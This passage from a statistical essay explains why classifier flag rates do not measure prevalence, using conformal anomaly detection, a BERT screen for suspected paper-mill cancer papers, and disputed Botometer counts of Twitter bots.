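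The alarm rate still does not measure prevalence. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and a limit of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least ten cases. A perfect detector finds all the anomalies if there are ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if there are five. Doubling the anomalies from 0.5% to 1% can therefore raise the typical alarm rate from zero to at least 1%.

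P-values can also show when a stream of data has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a running product that starts at 1. One version multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new case, so a p-value of 1% multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 50% by 0.71. If nothing has changed and the p-values are independent, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. But it would probably pass 100 quickly at the hotter site, as it would at a site full of faulty machines.

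### Weighted p-values

If normal cases differ between the two populations only in their mix, reweighting the calibration cases can make the p-values valid again. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, weight each calibration case as the bank weighted its labelled payments, except that the shares are calculated among normal cases only. In the p-value, each calibration case then counts by its weight, and the new case's own weight replaces the 1 that is added in the unweighted version.

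Suppose 900 of the 999 home readings come from lightly loaded machines and 99 from heavily loaded ones, which run hotter. At the new site, 60% of normal readings come from heavily loaded machines. The weights are about 0.44 for light loads and 6 for heavy loads. A new reading from a heavily loaded machine is no hotter than 19 of the home readings, all from heavily loaded machines:

- Without weights, its p-value is (19 + 1)/1,000, or 2%.
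- With weights, its p-value is (19 × 6 + 6)/1,000, or 12%.

A rule that flags p-values below 5% would flag the reading in the first case but not in the second.

Like the bank's reweighted estimates, the method needs overlap. If only five home readings had come from heavily loaded machines, each would have a weight of 120, and no reading from such a machine could have a p-value below 11%, however hot it was. The false alarms would disappear, but the detector could no longer find faults.

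Jin and Candès mostly assume that the weights are known, for example because someone deliberately included more women in a reference set of normal transactions. In one test, they used 41,188 marketing calls by a bank and treated the 4,640 successful ones as outliers. They changed the mix of customers by a known rule, so they knew the exact weights. On average, the share of flags that were false stayed within the limits they set. But a detector trained only on unsuccessful calls found far fewer successes than a classifier trained on both kinds.

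At a real new site, analysts would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, in which anomalies are mixed with normal cases. If the weights depended on temperature, widespread overheating would make hot readings look normal for the site. The weights would then hide the faults, just as refitting the threshold does. It is safer to base the weights on variables that faults do not affect, such as load or weather.

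The assumptions are partly testable. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes comparing the reweighted scores with those of a small labelled sample from the target population. If they differ, either the weights are wrong or the shift is not a pure change of mix. *WATCH* (2025) similarly treats extreme weighted p-values as a possible sign of concept shift or badly estimated weights.

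### Estimating the contamination itself

Some researchers try to estimate the share of anomalies directly instead of asking the user for it. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, do this in four steps:

1. Score every case with ten different detectors, so that each case becomes a point with ten coordinates.
2. Fit a set of bell-shaped clusters to the points, and let the data determine how many there are.
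3. Rank the clusters from most to least anomalous, preferring those with high scores and little spread.
4. Estimate the probability that the top cluster is anomalous, then the top two and so on, and combine these probabilities with the clusters' sizes.

The method gives a range of plausible values for the share of anomalies, with a probability for each. It assumes that every cluster is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous. The user must also estimate the probability that there are no anomalies and the probability that they make up more than 15% of the data. Both default to 1%. The method caps the expected share at 25%, on the grounds that anomalies must be rare.

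On 22 data sets, the method's estimates of the anomaly rate were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other methods. The method did poorly on some sets, including one of heart-rhythm records. An average error of 2.6 points may be acceptable if 10% of cases are anomalies, but it is larger than the anomaly rate itself if only 1% are.

Perini and colleagues fitted and tested the method on the same data, so their results do not show how well it works on a new population. If the company applied it to the hotter site alone, the healthy machines would probably form one large cluster, which the method would correctly treat as normal. But it would also treat the machines as normal if most of them were overheating because of a shared fault. If the company instead pooled both sites, and the hotter site supplied a tenth of the readings, its machines might form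 a small cluster with high anomaly scores. The method could then estimate that about 10% of readings were anomalies, even if no machine at either site was faulty.

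## Two disputed counts: fake cancer papers and Twitter bots

The bank's 12% is invented, but researchers have published real flag rates for unlabelled populations, and other researchers have disputed them. One is the rate of suspected fake papers in cancer research, and the others are rates of bots (automated accounts) on Twitter, now called X.

### Flagging one cancer paper in ten

Paper mills are businesses that write research papers, often with invented data, and sell the authorship to researchers who need publications. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, tried to find out how much of the cancer literature resembles their work:

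1. They took 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted and that the Retraction Watch database tagged as paper-mill products. These were the positives.
2. They added 2,202 control papers that they presumed to be genuine.
3. They trained BERT, a language model, to tell the two groups apart from the titles and abstracts alone. The model scored each sentence separately, and the paper's score was the average.
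4. They set a threshold that favoured few false positives, and ran the classifier on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

The classifier flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.87%. The 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% accounts only for sampling error in the flag rate.

The dispute is mostly about the controls. A random sample of cancer papers would have included some undetected fakes, so Scancar and colleagues chose papers that they considered very unlikely to be fake:

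| Share of controls | Source |
|---|---|
| 33% | Random papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper-mill retractions |
| 33% | Random papers from other countries in four elite journals: *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal* |
| 28% | 600 of the most cited papers from Taiwan |
| 5% | 101 papers from Chinese institutions in the same four journals |

They also removed any control that had drawn complaints on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published papers. This makes the negative labels cleaner, but it also makes the controls unlike most genuine papers. The controls include nothing like an ordinary honest study from a provincial hospital.

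They tested the classifier twice. The internal test used 551 papers held back from the original collection. The external test used 3,094 papers in which volunteer investigators had found manipulated images, together with 3,100 new controls from the three Nordic countries and the four journals.

| Test | Fake papers flagged (t) | Controls flagged (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
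| External | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The true positive rate t is the same in both tests, but the false positive rate f is five times as high in the first, a difference too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the external controls came only from the Nordic countries and the elite journals, while more than a quarter of the internal controls were Taiwanese. If all 12 internal false positives were Taiwanese or Chinese papers, f would be about 14% for that group.

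Scancar and colleagues describe a flag as a statistical screen, not an accusation, and acknowledge that the true labels are unknown. The "paper mill" tag depends on how Retraction Watch staff read each retraction notice, and manipulated images also occur in papers that no mill produced. The press release from QUT (2026), the university of the study's senior statistician, Adrian Barnett, repeats that the flags are not confirmed fraud. But the team also makes claims about prevalence rather than the flag rate. Barnett said that the problem was far larger than most people had realised, and the paper concludes that paper mills are a large and growing problem in cancer research.

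### What the error rates imply

If the measured error rates hold for the whole literature, the adjusted count turns the 9.87% into an estimated prevalence of 6.7% with the internal test's rates or 10.4% with the external test's. If f were instead 9.87% in the whole literature (a specificity of 90.1%), the classifier would flag that share of papers even if none were fake.

| False positive rate | Implied prevalence | Flags that are false |
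|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (external test) | 10.4% | 21,000 (8%) |
| 4.4% (internal test) | 6.7% | 108,000 (41%) |
| 7.5% | 3.0% | 192,000 (74%) |
| 9.87% | 0% | 261,000 (100%) |

The first and last rows differ by nine percentage points in f. Sampling error in the internal test spans about five of those nine points, because 12 false positives among 275 controls are compatible with an f from about 2.5% to 7.5%, and so with a prevalence from about 9% down to 3%.

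As an illustration, Scancar and colleagues calculate that about 70% of flags are correct if the prevalence is 10% and the classifier performs as it did in the internal test. But those figures imply a flag rate of 0.87 × 10% + 0.04 × 90%, or 12.3%, and the classifier flagged only 9.87%. Because the flag rate is known, the false-positive rate f determines the prevalence for a given true-positive rate t. If 10% of papers are fake and t is 87%, f must be about 1.3%, and around 12% of flags are false. If f is 4.4%, the prevalence is 6.7% and 41% of flags are false. Neither case gives the published 30% of flags being false.

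Other estimates are lower, but none measures the same thing. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) quotes Adam Day, whose company sells tools for spotting fake papers, as estimating that about 3% of biology and medicine papers are fake, and possibly a much higher share in fields such as cancer. It also reports that Jennifer Byrne, who co-wrote the classifier study, and her group had screened 12,000 cancer papers by 2022 and found errors that could point to a paper mill in nearly 6% of them. Honest researchers also make such errors, and a careful mill avoids them, so the true share of fakes could be lower or higher than 6%.

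### Groups with few flags

Papers from the early 2000s can serve as a negative control, because the first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s. The classifier flagged only about 1% of these papers. If almost none of them were fake, f was at most about 1% then, close to the figure from the external test.

This is weak evidence about later papers. The retracted papers in the training data date from 2007 to 2024 and peak in 2022. Many are about microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs, two kinds of genetic molecule that few cancer researchers were studying in 2002. An honest paper from that year could hardly resemble them, but an honest 2020 paper on microRNAs shares their vocabulary. Scancar and colleagues suggest that the low early figure may reflect the dates of the training data. That would also affect the trend, since the flag rate rose from about 1% to over 15% in the early 2020s as the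 literature came to look more like the training examples.

American papers are a more recent control, and the classifier flagged about 2% of them. Even if all of these flags were false, f for American papers would be only about 2%, so the 4.4% from the internal test can't apply to them. For all papers from outside China, the flag rate was 3.9%, and the adjusted count with f at 4.4% gives a prevalence slightly below zero. A single f for all countries therefore describes this classifier poorly. The 6.7% in the table assumes a single f, so it is doubtful too.

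### The papers from China

The classifier flagged 177,907 of 497,672 papers whose first author worked in China, or 36%. These make up 19% of the cancer papers but 68% of the flags. Two very different explanations fit:

| | Prevalence among Chinese papers | False positive rate among genuine Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|
| The error rates from the external test apply | 40% | 0.9% |
| One Chinese paper in ten is fake | 10% | 30% |

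In the first case, paper mills produced about 200,000 of China's cancer papers. In the second, the classifier flagged roughly 135,000 honest ones.

Neither can be dismissed. A 2022 report for publishers, which Scancar and colleagues cite, found that suspected paper-mill products made up 2% to 46% of submissions, depending on the journal, so 40% is not unheard of, although it would be remarkable for a whole country's published output. A false positive rate of 30% is also possible. Chinese institutions supplied most of the fake papers in the training data but only 5% of the controls, and all of those came from journals that publish very few ordinary studies. The classifier could therefore have learned to treat features such as routine gene studies, formulaic phrasing or a lack of professional editing as signs of a fake paper.

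The internal test would have contained only about 13 of the 101 Chinese controls. Even if the classifier flagged none of those 13, its actual false positive rate on such papers could be as high as 20%. The controls are also the least typical Chinese papers available.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the classifier simply flags papers by Chinese speakers. Its training controls included 600 papers from Taiwan, so it was trained on genuine papers by Mandarin speakers, though only highly cited ones. Flag rates were also high in countries where few authors speak Chinese, such as Iran (20%), Saudi Arabia (16%), Egypt (15%) and Pakistan (13%). Rates also varied greatly between journals. The classifier flagged 67% of the cancer papers in the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, nearly twice the Chinese average, so it can't be responding to the country alone. But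 it could still be responding to a subject or style that some journals attract.

Scancar and colleagues also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong genetic sequences or questionable cell lines. Using only titles and abstracts, it flagged 72% of them, twice the rate for papers from China. This is the best evidence in the study that the flags pick up something real, but the study lacks a comparison with papers of the same kind, from the same countries, whose sequences are correct. If the classifier also flagged, say, 65% of those, it would mainly be recognising gene studies.

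### The argument from missed fakes

Scancar and colleagues also argue that the classifier does not merely recognise Chinese writing, because it would then rarely miss a fake paper from China. Chinese papers made up 90% of the fakes it missed but only 47% of the validation papers, so it seems to have missed them unusually often.

The 47% is the wrong comparison, because it covers the controls as well as the fakes, and hardly any controls were Chinese. Only a fake paper can be a missed fake, so the 90% should be set against the Chinese share of the fakes. The published figures allow an estimate:

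1. The two validation sets together held 3,370 fake papers and 3,375 controls, or 6,745 in total. If 47% were Chinese, that is about 3,170 papers.
2. At most about 5% of the controls were Chinese, if they resembled the training controls. That is between 0 and about 170 papers.
3. So between 3,000 and 3,170 of the 3,370 fakes were Chinese, or 89% to 94%.

Chinese papers therefore made up about the same share of the missed fakes as of all the fakes. The classifier missed 12% to 13% of the Chinese fakes and between 12% and 22% of the others. These rates are compatible with no bias, and also with a bias towards flagging Chinese papers.

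Even with the right comparison group, the argument would be about t. The worry is about f, the share of honest Chinese papers that the classifier flags, and counting missed fakes cannot measure it. Scancar and colleagues add that false positives were rare, with 39 among 3,375 controls, but that rate only describes papers like the controls they chose.

### Citations and readers

A second study by Barnett's team looked for evidence outside the text. They ran the classifier on 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular cancer research journals. It flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%), including at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*, according to a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026). The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest. In two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal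 of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research*, 57% of citations came from flagged papers.

Day objected that earlier work had found false positives in the classifier, and that nobody knew whether these had affected the new result. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers might be genuine, but that in such a large sample this would not change the overall pattern.

A large sample only helps if the false flags are random. In that case they dilute the flagged group, so the true difference in citations is larger than the measured one. But if the classifier wrongly flags honest papers on particular subjects, the false flags could create the citation pattern, because papers on a narrow subject cite one another and popular subjects attract more citations.

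The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published the study. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers had 50% to 100% more citations than the others within three years, but fewer readers and fewer online visits. This combination is harder to explain by subject, since a popular subject should bring more readers as well as more citations. Mills selling citations along with papers would produce this pattern. A milder explanation is that many researchers in China read papers through other websites, which the publishers' counts would miss.

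The citation pattern makes it likely that the flagged group contains many paper-mill products, but it does not show how many. If fakes received three times as many citations as genuine papers, and half of the flagged papers were fake, the flagged group would have twice as many citations per paper as the rest. The ratio would be about the same if 90% of the flagged papers were fake and fakes received 2.1 times as many citations.

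A BMJ editorial on the first study called it timely and necessary, according to extracts in Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *BMJ*. But its support was for the method, and it said only that large-scale detection "might be feasible".

### An audit of the flagged papers

Most of the uncertainty lies in the Chinese papers, so checking a small sample of them would help most. Reviewers could examine 50 flagged Chinese papers chosen at random. About 49 should be fake if the external test's error rates hold, and about 12 if only one in ten of all Chinese papers is fake.

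No reviewer can be certain that a paper is fake. The bank could telephone its cardholders, but authors who bought a paper are unlikely to admit it, so reviewers would have to rely on reused images, impossible sequences and requests for raw data. If they recognised only 80% of fakes and wrongly flagged 20% of genuine papers, they would label about 39 of the 50 papers as fake in the first case and 17 in the second, still a clear difference.

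The same reviewers could not measure the overall prevalence of fakes, because they would call about 21% of unflagged papers fake when perhaps 1% or 2% are. So an audit could settle whether the flags are mostly right long before anyone could tell whether 6%, 8% or 10% of the literature is fake. The reviewers, like the bank's analysts, should not see the flags or, as far as possible, where the authors work.

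Negative controls would take less work. The classifier could be run on ordinary Taiwanese papers, not just the most cited, and on recent papers from China whose raw data other scientists have re-analysed successfully. Either test would show whether it flags honest work by Mandarin speakers. Scancar and colleagues suggest checking a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand. Outsiders can't run the classifier, because the team keeps it private so that paper mills cannot learn to evade it, but outsiders can ask for the list of flagged papers, which is enough for the audit.

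Three journals already use the classifier to screen submissions, with people making the final decisions. The journals' investigations will produce new labels, but mostly for flagged submissions.

### Counting bots with Botometer

Botometer is a classifier that gives a Twitter account a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means most like a bot. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans. It became the standard tool for social scientists, who usually chose a cut-off and counted every account above it as a bot.

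*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) lists several estimates of bot activity on Twitter. The Pew Research Center, using a cut-off of 0.43, attributed two-thirds of tweets linking to popular websites to automated accounts. Another study attributed 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election to bots. A third, with a cut-off of 0.76, counted 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots. The first two figures are shares of tweets, not accounts, so a few very active people whom Botometer mistook for bots could raise them substantially.

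To test the tool, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected 4,134 accounts whose nature they thought was clear:

- 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress, as humans.
- 928 accounts that were obviously bots, mostly in English, and 27 German-language bots. Many of these said openly that they were bots.
- 1,462 humans and 699 bots from a collection that Botometer's own developers had labelled.

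They requested every account's score once a day for three months in 2019. Botometer ranked the accounts fairly well overall, scoring a random bot above a random human 85% of the time. The figure was 93% when the humans were American politicians but only 77% when they were German politicians, with the same bots in both comparisons. The developers had reported 94% on their own data.

Ranking does not depend on how common bots are, but a count of bots does. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, which is an estimate for Twitter by Botometer's developers. They reported the precision and the true positive rate at cut-offs from published studies, one for the ordinary score and one for Botometer's separate estimate of the probability that an account is fully automated. The last two columns follow from their figures:

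| Accounts | Cut-off | Flagged accounts that are bots | Bots flagged (t) | Humans flagged (f) | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score 0.76 | 59% | 20% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| German politicians and bots | Score 0.76 | 24% | 10% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| All | Probability 0.25 | 55% | 29% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| German politicians and bots | Probability 0.25 | 30% | 18% | 7.4% | 9.0% |

In every row the flag rate is well below the true 15%, although between 41% and 76% of the flagged accounts are human. Botometer missed far more bots than it had false positives. A study could therefore call many people bots and still underestimate the number of bots.

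Such a count reveals little when t and f are as close as in the second row, at 10% and 5.6%. The flag rate would be 5.6% if there were no bots and 10% if every account were a bot, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate corresponds to about 23 points of prevalence. At these rates, the 9.9% of party followers flagged would imply that nearly all followers were bots, which is absurd. The figure would also fit a population without any bots in which Botometer wrongly flagged 9.9% of humans. That error rate is not far above the 5.6% for politicians, and there is reason to expect a higher one for followers, because most of the politicians whom Botometer misjudged had hardly tweeted, and many ordinary followers never tweet.

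The result also depends on the day the accounts are scored. On different days, 27% of the obvious bots and 7.4% of the German politicians scored both above and below the 0.76 cut-off. A study that called an account a bot if it ever passed the cut-off would flag more politicians than one that used a single day's scores.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on politicians, who are not typical users, and on bots that openly say what they are, which may be unlike those that pretend to be people. Many of the bots were creative projects, which Botometer's training data may not have covered, so the true positive rate of 10% to 20% might understate the rate for spam bots. The 15% share of bots is also an assumption. If the share were 5%, with the error rates in the first row, only about 30% of flagged accounts would be bots.

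### Replies and counter-replies

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found automation in only one account, whose owner had linked it to Facebook so that posts there also appeared on Twitter. Their argument is stronger on this point, since the other 26 flags were plainly wrong.

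The developers had also warned on Botometer's website against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. This is a fair defence of the tool, but it doesn't justify the studies that used cut-offs. Researchers could compare whole distributions of scores instead, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that the distributions differed between groups made up entirely of humans, and between mixtures with the same share of bots. A higher average score in one debate than in another is therefore weak evidence that the first has more bots. The developers released a new version in 2020 that performed better overall. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept this, but think its poor coverage of other languages and instability over time remain.

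In 2022, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil manually inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots based on Botometer scores. They reported that they could not find a single social bot, which they defined as an automated account that poses as a person to influence opinion. Most of the accounts belonged to ordinary people. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the studies had been describing false positives.

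Their result is strong evidence about the flagged accounts, but what it implies about the total number of bots depends on t, the share of bots that Botometer catches. If they had drawn 300 flagged accounts at random from a population with a flag rate of 9.9% and found no bots, the rule of three would put the limit at 1% of flagged accounts, or 0.1% of all accounts. If Botometer caught 10% of bots, at most 1% of all accounts would be bots. If the bots were well disguised and it caught only 1% of them, the limit would be 10%. Inspectors can also miss bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite research in which people recruited online failed to recognise sophisticated bots, though they expect experienced researchers to do better.

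In 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a likely reason for the gap between Botometer's published accuracy and its performance elsewhere. On most of the public data sets used to train and test bot detectors, a few simple yes-or-no rules did almost as well as the most complex tools, but classifiers trained on some data sets did badly on others. The high accuracy came largely from how each set was collected and labelled. The news articles that a classifier could sort by publisher had the same problem, and the controls in the cancer study raise the same concern.

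Bot researchers, including some of Botometer's developers, have since answered the critics in a joint article. They accept that their field has suffered from exaggerated results and careless use of tools, but argue that some critics also rely on fallacies, such as concluding that bots do not exist because one detector failed. They are right that this conclusion does not follow, but the published counts remain unsupported.

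### What the bot counts would need

Part of the disagreement is about what "bot" means. An account that posts weather reports automatically is a bot by Botometer's definition, but not a social bot in Gallwitz and Kreil's sense. A politician who schedules posts in advance is somewhere in between. Two researchers could agree on what every account does and still report different prevalences, so a count needs a written definition that two people can apply independently and get the same result.

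It also needs an f for ordinary users and a t for the bots that matter. Survey companies know that their respondents are real people, so researchers could ask respondents for their account names and count how many the classifier flags. That would be a far better negative control than members of parliament. To estimate t, researchers can run their own bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser describe a team that did this, and Botometer could not classify the accounts precisely. However, a researcher's bot may not behave like a professional campaign's.

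Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that anyone who counts bots check every flagged account by hand or, if there are too many, a random sample stratified by language and topic. An estimate of prevalence also needs labels for accounts the classifier did not flag, and those labels are the least reliable, because the bots it misses are those most like people.

Twitter itself could do better, because it can see which software and internet address each post comes from. Outsiders cannot, and in 2023 Twitter ended the free data access that academic tools depended on. The older studies are also becoming harder to check. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected their scores, about 16% of the accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled were already missing, private or without tweets. If Twitter had suspended more bots than humans by then, an audit of the remaining accounts would find too few bots,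 and nobody could tell from those accounts how many bots were gone.
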